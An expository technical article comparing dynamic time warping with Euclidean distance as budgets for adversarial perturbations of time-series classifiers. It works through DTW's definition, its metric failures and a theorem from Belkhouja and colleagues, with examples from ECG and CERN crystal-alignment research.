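# Dynamic time warping as a measure of perturbation size for adversarial time series

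## What is an adversarial time series, and what does dynamic time warping measure?

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage trace of a heartbeat, the readings of a phone's motion sensor or the hourly load on a power grid. An adversarial time series is one that somebody has altered slightly so that a computer program puts it in the wrong class, although a person would still interpret it the same way. Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series by lining them up in time, stretching parts of either one to improve the match, and then adding up the remaining differences. Engineers developed it in the 1970s to recognise spoken words. More recently, researchers who study adversarial examples have used it to measure how large an alteration is.

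The size of an adversarial perturbation is usually measured by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two series at each time step. Because it compares only samples at the same time step, a signal that arrives a moment late counts as heavily altered even if its shape is intact. Under DTW, the distance for the same delay can be zero. Whether DTW is the better measure depends on what counts as a "slight" change, and the literature is not consistent about that.

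### Series, classifiers and budgets

A time series with $n$ channels and $T$ time steps is a grid of numbers, $X \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times T}$, with one row per sensor and one column per time step. A heart monitor with a single lead has $n = 1$. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego et al., 2026) studies a two-channel case, a neural network that helps operators of CERN's Large Hadron Collider align a bent crystal beside the beam. The operators rotate the crystal until it steers stray particles into an absorber, while two radiation monitors record the losses. The network takes windows of up to 630 samples from both monitors and classifies each window as showing channelling, no channelling, or a weaker trapping effect that operators do not want. A wrong "channelling" classification could end the search at a poor angle.

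A classifier, then, is a function $F$ that takes such a grid and returns a label. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, call $X_{adv}$ an adversarial example of $X$ if

$$DIST(X_{adv}, X) \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad F(X_{adv}) \ne F(X).$$

The budget $\delta$ is the largest distance allowed between the original signal and the altered one. An attack is a search within this budget for a signal that $F$ misclassifies. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) instead require a misclassification and search for the smallest change that produces it. An untargeted attack succeeds if $F$ assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if $F$ assigns a specific wrong label. The attack success rate is the share of altered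 inputs that produce the error the attacker wanted.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) drops the distance and counts any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, however little it resembles an earlier input. Most work on time series keeps the budget, and so still needs a choice of $DIST$. A single limit may not be enough. Fink and colleagues give each radiation monitor its own limit, because the two channels vary on different scales, and they let part of the disturbance be common to both, because both monitors respond to the same beam. They also found that a careless attack can alter the zeros that the software adds to fill out a short window, which no disturbance of the real signal could do.

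### Small, unnoticed and label-preserving

Neither version of the definition mentions a human observer. An observer becomes relevant when one assumes that a small enough $DIST$ guarantees something about how the signal looks or what it means. People often conflate three claims here: that the altered signal is close to the original under some distance measure, that nobody would notice the change, and that the correct class is still the same.

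*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the point that closeness in the standard norms (the family of distances that includes the Euclidean) may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two inputs to look alike. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a photograph shifted by one pixel, which is a subtle change to the eye but a large one by any of these norms. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives an example of the opposite, in which removing a few important edges from an image makes a big difference to people but a small one in the norm. Gilmer and colleagues also observe that whether people notice a change depends on how long they have to look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. Calling a change "imperceptible" is therefore a claim about people under stated viewing conditions, which a distance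 can at best approximate.

An obvious change to an input can leave its class the same. In another of Gilmer and colleagues' examples, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match needs to get past an automated copyright filter. The stream has to keep the content, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight.

A small distance also does not guarantee that the label stays the same. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared handwritten digits and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in Euclidean distance, closer than a digit was to a noisy copy of itself. Belkhouja and colleagues report that WISDM, a dataset of human movement, contains signals from different classes at a Euclidean distance of 2 or less, while two standard attacks needed a limit of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the signals. They do not report how common such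 close pairs are, but a limit large enough to turn a signal from one class into one from another cannot by itself guarantee that the label stays correct.

It is also less clear what determines the correct label for a time series. Experts labelled the CERN examples by judging 1,689 windows from past scans, so the correct class there is what a trained reader sees. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues open with a different case, in which the light spectrum of a coffee sample is altered so that a network classifies cheap Robusta beans as the more valuable Arabica. The label depends on the type of bean, whatever the spectrum looks like. Since altering the spectrum doesn't change the beans, the useful test is whether Robusta would plausibly produce the altered spectrum.

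### The standard attacks and the standard defence

Three attacks serve as baselines in most of the work on time series, and all of them came over from images.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. A network's loss $J$ is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of $J$ tells the attacker, for each sample, whether raising or lowering it would make matters worse. FGSM moves every sample by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

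$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, Y)).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps and, after each one, brings the result back inside the budget. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran FGSM and a simple iterative method of this type, which clips each sample to within 0.1 of its original value, on the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a public collection of time-series problems. FGSM reduced average accuracy by 43.2%, and the iterative method reduced it by 56.89%. Networks trained on short series were harder to fool, which may be because the same per-sample limit allows a smaller total change on a shorter signal. If every sample moves by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is $0.1\sqrt{T}$, about 0.49 for 24 samples and 1.0 for 100.

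Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack minimises the sum of two terms, one that falls as the network moves towards the wrong answer and one that grows with the size of the change. It sets no fixed limit on that size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) contrasts clipping, which enforces a fixed limit, with a penalty like the one used here. The penalty version tends to find smaller changes but takes longer.

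All three need the network's gradients, so they assume white-box access, in which the attacker knows the model completely. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attackers commonly build the adversarial example on their own model and then use it on the hidden one, which it often fools too. This is called transfer. Belkhouja and colleagues use the strictest black-box setting, with no queries to the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) proposes both white-box and black-box attacks that work on older classifiers without gradients as well as on neural networks.

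The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples with their original labels. *R-LPIPS* (2023) counts the version based on PGD among the strongest defences supported by experiment rather than proof. At CERN, Fink and colleagues used adversarial training to raise accuracy under attack by up to 18.6% without reducing accuracy on clean data. But the method depends on the altered signal still belonging to its original class. If it doesn't, training on the old label teaches the network a mistake, and Belkhouja and colleagues give this as a main reason for abandoning Euclidean budgets.

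### How dynamic time warping works

Two people rarely say the same word at the same speed, and one may draw out a vowel. Sakoe and Chiba's 1978 paper on DTW handled this by matching each moment of one recording to the best-fitting moment of the other, while keeping the moments in order. The method then spread to data mining. Lemire's *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) lists applications to handwriting, signatures, killer-whale calls, chromosomes and searching for a tune by humming it. The simplest DTW classifier gives a new series the label of the closest labelled series, and *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification via Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) still describes this method as a strong baseline.

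The matching is an alignment path, an ordered list of index pairs $(i, j)$ that each match sample $i$ of one series to sample $j$ of the other. The path starts at $(1,1)$ and ends at the last sample of both series, and each step increases $i$, $j$, or both by one (Jain, 2019, *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant*). Every sample is therefore matched, the path never moves backwards in either series, and a sample in one series may match several samples in the other. For two series of length $T$, a path has between $T$ and $2T-1$ pairs.

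The cost of a path is the sum of $d(x_i, z_j)$ over its pairs, where $d$ is usually the squared difference, and DTW is the cost of the cheapest path. Trying them all is hopeless for long signals, since even two series of six samples have 1,683 possible paths. The way out is a table. Let $C(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ samples of $x$ with the first $j$ samples of $z$. Any path that reaches $(i,j)$ came from one of three neighbouring cells, so

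$$C(i,j) = \min\{C(i-1,j-1),\; C(i-1,j),\; C(i,j-1)\} + d(x_i, z_j),$$

with $C(1,1) = d(x_1, z_1)$ and cells outside the table counted as infinite. The answer stands in the last cell, $C(T,T)$.

Take a flat signal with one spike, $x = (0,0,3,0,0,0)$, and a copy that arrives one step late, $z = (0,0,0,3,0,0)$. With squared differences, a pair costs 9 if it matches the spike to a zero and nothing otherwise. Filling in the table row by row gives:

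| $C(i,j)$ | $z_1=0$ | $z_2=0$ | $z_3=0$ | $z_4=3$ | $z_5=0$ | $z_6=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $x_2=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $x_3=3$ | 9 | 9 | 9 | **0** | 9 | 18 |
| $x_4=0$ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_5=0$ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_6=0$ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The bold cell pairs the spike in $x$ with the spike in $z$. One optimal path is (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5), (5,6), (6,6). It matches the first zero of $x$ to the first two zeros of $z$, then each value of $x$ to the value of $z$ one step later, until the last two zeros of $x$ both match the final zero of $z$. The DTW is 0.

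The diagonal path matches each time step with itself, so it pairs the spike of $x$ at step 3 and the spike of $z$ at step 4 with zeros. The squared differences sum to $9 + 9 = 18$, which is the squared Euclidean distance. Deleting the spike entirely would give a squared distance of only 9. In squared Euclidean distance, a delay of one step is therefore twice as large a change as deleting the only event in the signal. Under DTW the distance for the deletion is still 9, because the spike can only be matched with a zero.

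Jain's analysis shows that the DTW of two series is zero if and only if both can be made from some shorter series by repeating samples. Both signals in the example can be made this way from $(0,3,0)$, so their DTW is exactly zero despite the delay.

### Running time, windows and several channels

The table has $T^2$ cells, so two series of 1,000 samples need a million cells, and doubling their length quadruples the work. This is manageable for a single comparison but a burden for an attacker who has to repeat it after every small adjustment. The minimum in the formula also makes gradient methods harder to use, which is why smoothed, differentiable versions of DTW exist. People who search large databases avoid most of the work by using lower bounds that are quick to compute, of which Keogh's is the best known.

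A warping window forbids matches between samples more than $w$ steps apart. This leaves only a band of cells around the diagonal, so the running time is proportional to $wT$. Lemire gives a tenth of the signal's length as a typical width. The window also changes the measure. At $w = 0$ only the diagonal path remains, and DTW becomes the ordinary distance. Widening the window can lower the DTW value but never raise it. In the six-sample example, the squared DTW value drops from 18 to 0 when $w$ goes from 0 to 1. The choice of window therefore matters as much as $\delta$ when setting a budget, since it limits how far an attacker can shift part of a signal without increasing the DTW value.

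Authors also differ on whether to take the square root of the smallest total difference along any warping path. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, take the root, as in the Euclidean distance, and so does Jain. Belkhouja and colleagues do not, and they compare the total with the squared Euclidean distance. When the differences are squared, a budget of 4 in their convention is a budget of 2 in the other, which is easy to miss when comparing results across papers.

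When a series has several channels, Belkhouja and colleagues let $x_i$ and $z_j$ be whole columns of the grid and compute $d$ between them, so all channels share one path. Suppose the spike from the example appears in two channels and an attacker delays it in only one. No shared path can line up both channels, and the smallest total along any shared path is 18, the same as the squared Euclidean distance. Aligning each channel separately and adding the results would give 0. The shared path seems more sensible when the sensors record the same event, as they do at CERN, because a lag in one sensor then breaks a relation that a reader of the signal may rely on.

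### Why DTW is not a metric

A metric is a distance that is never negative, is zero only between identical objects, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so going from $x$ to $z$ directly is never longer than going by way of $y$. DTW is never negative and is the same in both directions, but, as Jain notes, it lacks the other two properties. In the delayed spike example above, two different signals have a DTW distance of zero.

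*Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* gives a short counterexample to the triangle inequality for DTW. With absolute differences, the DTW distance is 1 from (1) to (1,2) and 0 from (1,2) to (1,2,2), but 2 from (1) to (1,2,2). A construction of Lemire's, shortened here to five samples, shows that the inequality also fails for series of equal length. It uses $(0,0,0,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1,1,0)$. If DTW is the square root of the summed squared differences, the distance is 1 from the first series to the second and 0 from the second to the third, but $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ from the first to the third. A repeated sample adds to the distance each time it occurs if the other series has no equal sample to match it.

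How often DTW violates the triangle inequality depends on the data. Lemire tested 100,000 triples of series of each of three artificial types. He found no violations in white noise or in a standard set of simple shapes, but with squared differences 15% of the random-walk triples violated the inequality. An earlier study that he cites found none in about 15 million triples of voice recordings. He also proved a weaker inequality that always holds: the distance between two series is at most $\sqrt{2w+1}$ times the sum of their distances to a third (or $\sqrt{T}$ times, if that is smaller). For 100 samples and a window of 10, the factor is about 4.6. If an attacker alters a signal twice and each alteration has a DTW distance of 1, the triangle inequality would limit the total distance to 2, but the weaker inequality limits it only to 9.2. The only safe way to check a perturbation budget is therefore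 to measure the final signal against the original.

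## Why does Euclidean distance misjudge how noticeable a change is?

Euclidean distance overstates changes in timing, which often leave a signal looking the same. It can also understate a spike or jitter on a smooth trace, which a reader notices immediately. These errors have different causes, and fixing one may not reduce the other.

### A short delay can cost as much as heavy noise

In the six-sample example, a delay of one step had a squared distance of 18. A spike one sample wide is an extreme case, so it is worth repeating the calculation on a sine wave, which is about as smooth as a signal can be. Suppose someone delays a sine of height 1 by a phase $\varphi$. At a point $\theta$ of the wave, the sample changes by

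$$\sin\theta - \sin(\theta - \varphi) = 2\sin(\varphi/2)\,\cos(\theta - \varphi/2).$$

Over whole periods the squared cosine averages one half, so the mean squared change per sample is

$$2\sin^2(\varphi/2) = 1 - \cos\varphi.$$

Independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\sigma^2$ per sample to the squared Euclidean distance on average. Noise with $\sigma = \sqrt{1-\cos\varphi}$ therefore has the same Euclidean size as the delay.

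| Delay, as a share of one period | Squared change per sample | Standard deviation of equally large noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 1/20 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1/10 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

In Euclidean distance, delaying a sine wave of amplitude 1 by a tenth of its period changes it as much as adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. The noise would make the curve visibly ragged, while the delayed wave is still a perfect sine. A person could see the delay by laying one trace over the other, but not from the altered trace alone. A delay of a sixth of a period produces a mean squared difference of 0.5, the same as replacing the wave with a flat line at zero.

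Euclidean distance exaggerates a delay more when the signal is steeper. A delay of 10 milliseconds is a hundredth of a period for a wave that repeats once a second, and a tenth of a period for one that repeats ten times a second. The same delay is therefore equivalent to noise of 0.04 in the first wave and 0.44 in the second. This is also why moving the narrow spike in the six-sample series produced such a large Euclidean distance.

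A change of tempo is worse still, because the misalignment grows over time. Belkhouja and colleagues mention the Doppler effect, which shifts a signal's frequency when its source moves. If a copy of the sine runs 1% fast, it is half a period ahead after 50 periods. The squared difference per sample is then the average of $1-\cos\varphi$ as $\varphi$ grows from 0 to $\pi$, which is 1, twice the value for the flat line. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same error with a drawing in which a small shift or rescaling in time raises the Euclidean distance from 0.2 to 1.4, while the DTW distance stays at 0.2.

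### Why normalising the data does not help

Most people who work with time series normalise them first. Z-normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while min-max normalisation rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Both remove differences in level and scale, but not delays. If nothing runs off the end of the window, a delayed copy has the same mean, spread, minimum and maximum as the original, so normalisation transforms both series in the same way and only rescales the Euclidean distance between them.

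For z-normalised series of length $T$, the squared Euclidean distance is $2T(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between samples at the same time step. The delayed sine has $r = \cos\varphi$, so normalisation doesn't remove the penalty for delay. In the spike example, $r$ is $-0.2$ and the squared distance is 14.4, which places the delayed spike further from the original than an uncorrelated series, whose squared distance would be 12.

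Belkhouja and colleagues also reject normalisation as a solution, because it corrects for scale but not for shifts or warping. Another option they consider is preprocessing with a method such as GRAIL, which converts each series into a list of features that preserves a chosen measure of similarity, which may be DTW. Distances between these lists could tolerate a delay. They object that nobody can convert the features back into a signal, which an attacker needs to feed to the classifier.

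### A visible bump can cost very little

Adding a bump of height 1 at the fifth step of the same six-sample series, $(0,0,3,0,0,0)$, gives $(0,0,3,0,1,0)$. The squared distance from the original is 1, compared with 18 for the one-step delay. If the series were a heartbeat, the delay would leave one normal beat, while the bump would add a second, smaller peak.

A different budget cannot fix this, because Euclidean distance ranks the two changes in the wrong order. Any Euclidean limit that allows the delay also allows the bump. A limit of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$, just enough for the delay, would even let an attacker add a second spike of height 4.24, taller than the real one.

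One reason is that the standard distances were borrowed from work on images, where a single altered value is much harder to see than in a time series. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *TSFool*. They changed one pixel of a photograph by up to 37.72%, and the change is hard to spot. Changing one value by 37.72% in a trace from ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings, produced an obvious spike. Both changes have the same size under the $l_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. The researchers call this a toy case, and the comparison is uneven because a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels and an ECG200 trace has 96 samples.

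*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) takes an array of numbers between −1 and 1, alters a few of them by 0.1, and draws both versions as grey-scale images and as line curves. The differences stand out more in the curves, although the numbers are the same. A line plot turns value into height and joins each sample to its neighbours, so one altered value bends the line on both sides. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) likens altering one point of a series to altering a whole row or column of an image.

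### The distance ignores the order of the changes

Euclidean distance depends on the sizes of the changes, but not on their signs or the time steps where they occur. Raising every sample by 0.1 gives the same distance as alternately raising and lowering samples by 0.1, even though the first edit shifts the whole curve up slightly and the second adds a sawtooth pattern. The same is true of the $l_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the $l_\infty$ norm.

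Standard attacks can make changes that are more noticeable than their Euclidean distance suggests. FGSM changes every sample by the same amount, and neighbouring samples often move in the same direction, so the change tends to form flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that PGD leaves such square waves on heart traces, which they describe as not physiologically plausible. They smoothed the change by averaging it over neighbouring samples during the search for an adversarial example. Clinicians could tell 95% of the PGD versions from the originals, but only 62% of the smoothed ones, where guessing would give 50%.

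Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a Euclidean penalty. Their altered trace had runs of small peaks in several places, which they consider almost impossible in a cardiac rhythm. They replaced the penalty with a smoothness measure, the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the change:

$$d_{smooth}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}),$$

where $\delta$ is here the change itself and not the budget. The uniform rise of 0.1 scores zero on this measure and the sawtooth scores about 0.04. Viewers judged the smooth versions closer to the original than the Euclidean ones in 81% of comparisons.

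How well smoothness handles delays depends on the signal. For a sine with 100 samples per period, the measure scores the noise about 500 times higher than a delay of the same Euclidean size, correctly ranking the noise as more noticeable. But in the six-sample series, moving the spike scores 27 times as much as adding the bump, so the measure exaggerates the timing change even more than squared Euclidean distance, where the ratio was 18. It is also unclear whether DTW removes the spikes, since in an example that Chen and colleagues drew, an attack using a differentiable version of DTW left suspicious spikes too.

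Researchers also disagree about which changes stand out. Gu and colleagues argue that level shifts are the conspicuous part of a square wave and that fast oscillation passes as noise. Their attack therefore filters out the slow part of the change, almost the reverse of what Han and Chen do. Gu and colleagues and Han and colleagues both object to square waves, which contain slow shifts as well as abrupt edges, but the first group removes the shifts and the second removes the edges. Fast jitter probably passes as noise only on a trace that is already noisy.

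Gu and colleagues scored visibility by Euclidean distance, DTW and the amount of slow change, but did not test it with viewers. Euclidean distance and DTW sometimes rank attacks differently. On heartbeat data with one of their three classifiers, the iterative version of FGSM made a smaller change than plain FGSM by Euclidean distance (14.90 against 15.82) but a larger one by DTW (244.18 against 215.74). Without viewers' judgements, we can't tell which ranking is right.

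### The evidence that DTW separates classes better

In a 2022 paper, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa make the main case for replacing Euclidean distance with DTW. Much of their evidence is about class labels rather than how noticeable a change is. They argue that if a Euclidean budget is large enough for an attack, the perturbations it allows may move a signal into another class, and that this is less likely with a DTW budget.

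In the WISDM movement data, some signals from different classes are no more than 2 apart in Euclidean distance, and PGD or FGSM needs a perturbation limit of 2 to succeed on most signals. It is unclear whether that limit applies to the whole change or to each sample. FGSM and PGD often use a per-sample limit, which would allow changes far larger than 2 in Euclidean distance (up to 20 for a signal of 100 samples). In either case, the attacks can change a signal by at least the distance between the closest signals from different classes.

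That is a good argument against a Euclidean limit of 2 on WISDM, but a much weaker one for DTW. In the authors' convention, the DTW distance between two signals never exceeds their squared Euclidean distance, because the diagonal path is always available. Two signals 2 apart in Euclidean distance are therefore at most 4 apart in DTW, so a DTW limit of 4 would include the same pair. Evidence that attacks succeed within a DTW limit smaller than the gap between classes would favour DTW, but the WISDM figures cover only Euclidean distance.

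The other evidence is a set of maps that Belkhouja and colleagues made with multi-dimensional scaling, which places each signal as a point on a page so that distances on the page match the measured distances as closely as possible. On SC, a dataset in the UCR archive, signals of the same class form clearer clusters under DTW than under Euclidean distance. In maps of SC and a second dataset, Plane, the classes are also heavily mixed under the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms.

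If same-class signals are closer together under DTW, a small DTW budget around a typical signal is less likely to include a signal of another class. The maps support this for the datasets they show. They are weaker evidence for a more general claim, partly because a two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances, so two classes that overlap on the map may be well apart in the full data. DTW distances are also hard to map because they can violate the triangle inequality, which distances on a page always obey.

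More importantly, each point on a map is a signal recorded or generated for the dataset. An attacker can produce signals that lie between or outside those points, and will look for the worst one within the budget. Good clustering among ordinary signals does not show what class such a signal belongs to, or whether a person would notice the change.

The choice of datasets also affects how useful DTW appears. *Deep Time Warping for Multiple Time Series Alignment* (2025) points out that people aligned some of the UCR datasets by hand, and that warping has no noticeable effect on already aligned sets such as OliveOil and Meat. DTW works best on datasets with variable timing, and two datasets are too few to establish which situation is more common.

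Belkhouja and colleagues' own results show that the clean separation of classes under DTW on SC doesn't carry over to the datasets on which they test their attack. If it did, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest signal under DTW would almost always be right, but on their five main datasets its accuracy ranges from 38% to 85%. On Epilepsy it reaches 56%, while a neural network trained on the same data reaches 95%, so DTW doesn't capture much of the information that distinguishes the classes. These figures don't show that Euclidean distance would do better, because the comparison doesn't include a Euclidean version of the classifier.

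### What papers from 2025 and 2026 use

This criticism of the standard norms is now common, but many of the papers that repeat it focus on implausible shapes and hardly mention timing. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) reports that altering a raw heart trace often produces waveforms that no heart would produce. Its attack alters the network's internal representation of the trace and converts the result back into a signal, which keeps the signal close to plausible patterns. *SCAR* (2025), also on heart traces, smooths the gradient before each step because the raw gradient often contains high-frequency noise.

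*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) drew on discussions with domain experts to identify four kinds of change for a classifier that reads spin-rate and friction signals: random noise, a slow linear drift, a rescaling of the whole signal, and missing data. None of these is a delay, but the drift shows that Euclidean distance can overstate a change even when there is no time warping. A drift of 0.01 per step over 100 samples ends only 1 unit from the original signal, yet its Euclidean distance is 5.8, the same as that of a single spike of height 5.8.

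Other recent work still limits the change to each sample. Fink and colleagues use the $l_\infty$ norm and base the limits for their two radiation monitors on the standard deviation of each monitor's noise. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines a perturbation as added noise within a small bound $\epsilon$, but adds a condition about time that differs from DTW's. A forecaster's input windows overlap, so the same measurement appears in several inputs, and the attacker has to change it by the same amount in each.

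Neither of these papers defends the norms as a model of what people see. At CERN, the per-sample limit represents noise in the monitors. It is a sensible choice for that purpose because engineers can measure the standard deviation of a monitor's noise, which doesn't depend on how the trace looks to an operator.

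## Which changes does a DTW limit permit that a Euclidean limit forbids?

A DTW limit permits every change that a Euclidean limit with the same budget permits. It usually also lets parts of the signal arrive early or late, or last for more or fewer time steps. Belkhouja and colleagues state this as a theorem and treat it as a reason to prefer DTW. The theorem is nearly right, but it doesn't justify that preference.

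### The Euclidean set lies inside the DTW set

The theorem uses the convention without the square root and compares two sets of altered signals $z$ around an original $x$:

$$\{z : DTW(x,z) \le \delta\} \supset \{z : \|x-z\|_2^2 \le \delta\}.$$

The claim is that the DTW set is always strictly larger. The inclusion itself is easy to prove. Because the diagonal path is always available,

$$DTW(x,z) \le \sum_i (x_i - z_i)^2 = \|x-z\|_2^2.$$

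If the right-hand side is at most $\delta$, so is the left.

A DTW limit is certain to permit every change that an equal Euclidean limit permits only if DTW sums the squared differences between matched samples. Belkhouja and colleagues allow other measures of difference, and the guarantee fails with absolute differences. Suppose an attacker raises all ten samples of a flat signal by 0.1. The squared Euclidean distance is 0.1, but the absolute differences add up to 1, so a limit of 0.1 permits the change under Euclidean distance and forbids it under DTW. The guarantee can also fail if one limit applies to a squared distance and the other to the square root of one.

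### When DTW permits nothing extra

The published proof that the DTW set is strictly larger has a gap. It uses an altered signal whose optimal warping path is not the diagonal and whose squared Euclidean distance exceeds its DTW distance. The next step, that the squared Euclidean distance also exceeds $\delta$, does not follow, because both distances may be below $\delta$.

Whether the claim holds depends on what it costs to leave the diagonal. Both series have $T$ samples, so if a path matches one sample of $x$ to two altered samples, it must elsewhere match two neighbouring samples of $x$ to a single altered one. Repeating a sample is free, because the attacker can copy its value exactly. Merging two samples is free only if they are equal. Otherwise the best single value is their mean, and

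$$(x_i - z_j)^2 + (x_{i+1} - z_j)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(x_i - x_{i+1})^2.$$

The squared differences along any path other than the diagonal therefore sum to at least half the squared gap between some pair of neighbouring samples. If $\delta$ is less than half the smallest such squared gap in $x$, only the diagonal path can stay within the limit, so the DTW and Euclidean limits permit exactly the same signals.

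The shortest counterexample to the theorem is $x = (0, 10)$ with $\delta = 0.01$. DTW permits no extra changes to a two-sample signal, whatever the limit, because every path has to match first sample with first and last with last. For the three-sample signal $x = (0, 10, 20)$, the DTW and Euclidean limits permit the same signals as long as $\delta$ is below 50, which is half the squared gap between adjacent samples. At $\delta = 50$, DTW also permits $(5, 20, 20)$, which replaces the first two samples with their mean and repeats the third. Its squared Euclidean distance from $x$ is 125.

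A constant signal is another exception. Every path matches each altered sample at least once, always to the same value, so no path can have a smaller total than the diagonal, and the sets coincide at any budget. For all other signals with three or more samples, the theorem holds exactly when $\delta$ is at least half the smallest squared gap.

Few long recordings are exceptions in practice, because they usually contain two neighbouring samples that are almost equal. But the condition shows that a DTW limit permits extra changes in timing where the signal is flat, or where the samples are so dense that neighbours differ little compared with $\delta$.

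The changes an attacker may make to a wave can therefore depend on its sampling rate. If a sine of height 1 is sampled four times per period, at its crests, troughs and zero crossings, the samples are 0, 1, 0, −1. Every squared gap between neighbouring samples is 1, so a DTW limit below 0.5 permits nothing that an equal Euclidean limit forbids. With 100 samples per period, an attacker can hold one crest for five extra steps, keep the wave five steps late for almost a whole period, and catch up at the next crest by merging six samples into one. The squared Euclidean distance of this change is 4.9, while its DTW distance is at most about 0.0002.

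Noise makes such changes larger under DTW. If each sample carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, merging two neighbours on a flat stretch adds $\sigma^2$ on average to DTW's sum of squared differences, although an attacker can look for pairs that happen to be close in value.

### No fixed factor converts one budget into the other

Suppose a signal is flat except for a one-sample peak of height $H$, with flat samples on both sides. Moving the peak by one step gives a DTW distance of 0 and a squared Euclidean distance of $2H^2$, which was 18 for the earlier spike of height 3 and is 20,000 for a peak of height 100. No fixed factor can convert a DTW limit into a Euclidean one, because moving a tall enough peak exceeds any Euclidean limit while the DTW distance stays at 0.

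Even a DTW limit of zero permits every signal that differs from the original only in how many times samples repeat in a row. Collapsing each run of repeats to a single sample gives what Jain (2018), in *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance*, calls the condensed form. The condensed form of the six-sample series is $(0,3,0)$, which can be stretched back to six samples in ten ways. One result is $(0,3,3,3,3,0)$, in which the spike lasts four steps instead of one and the squared Euclidean distance from the original is 27. For a flat signal of 100 samples with a single spike in its interior, 4,851 signals of the same length are at DTW distance zero. If all neighbouring samples in a signal differ, the only signal of the same length at distance zero is the original.

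The attacker also keeps the rest of the budget after changing the timing. For a path $P$, let $n_j$ be the number of samples of $x$ that it matches to $z_j$, and let $m_j$ be their mean. The cost of the path is then

$$dist_P(x,z) = \sum_j n_j (z_j - m_j)^2 + S_P,$$

where $S_P$ adds up the squared deviations of the matched samples from their means. $S_P$ is the price of the warp, and the attacker can spend the remaining $\delta - S_P$ on changing values around the warped copy $(m_1, \dots, m_T)$. Each affordable path gives one such region, and the DTW set is all of them together. The Euclidean set is the region for the diagonal path. In the six-sample series, an attacker with a budget of 1 can delay the spike for free and still add a bump of height 1, giving $(0,0,0,3,1,0)$, whose squared Euclidean distance is 19.

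A DTW limit restricts some other changes just as much as a Euclidean limit does. Adding a second spike of height 3 two steps after the first has size 9 under both measures, because the original has only one spike, and a path that matches both spikes to it must also match the dip between them to it. A DTW limit therefore lets an attacker move and stretch events but restricts adding or removing them.

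### A larger set is not a better one

Belkhouja and colleagues conclude from the theorem that DTW has "an appropriate bias" for time series. Liu and colleagues make a milder claim, that DTW attacks are more effective because the permitted set is larger. A larger set can't hurt an attacker who searches it well, though searching it well is a separate difficulty. But doubling a Euclidean budget also gives a strictly larger set, and nobody would take that as evidence that the doubled budget suits time series better.

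At the same $\delta$, a DTW limit permits every signal that a Euclidean limit permits, including any from another class, so the theorem also undermines the complaint that a Euclidean limit permits such signals. Belkhouja and colleagues illustrate their argument with a drawing in which the neighbourhoods of signals extend into another class under Euclidean distance but not under DTW. By their theorem, this cannot happen if both neighbourhoods have the same $\delta$.

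DTW can exclude such signals only if its budget is smaller and chosen separately. The one-step delay and the bump of height 1 from the six-sample example show how this could work.

| Limit on the squared distance | Permitted under Euclidean distance | Permitted under DTW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Neither | Delay |
| 1 | Bump | Delay and bump |
| 18 | Delay and bump | Delay and bump |

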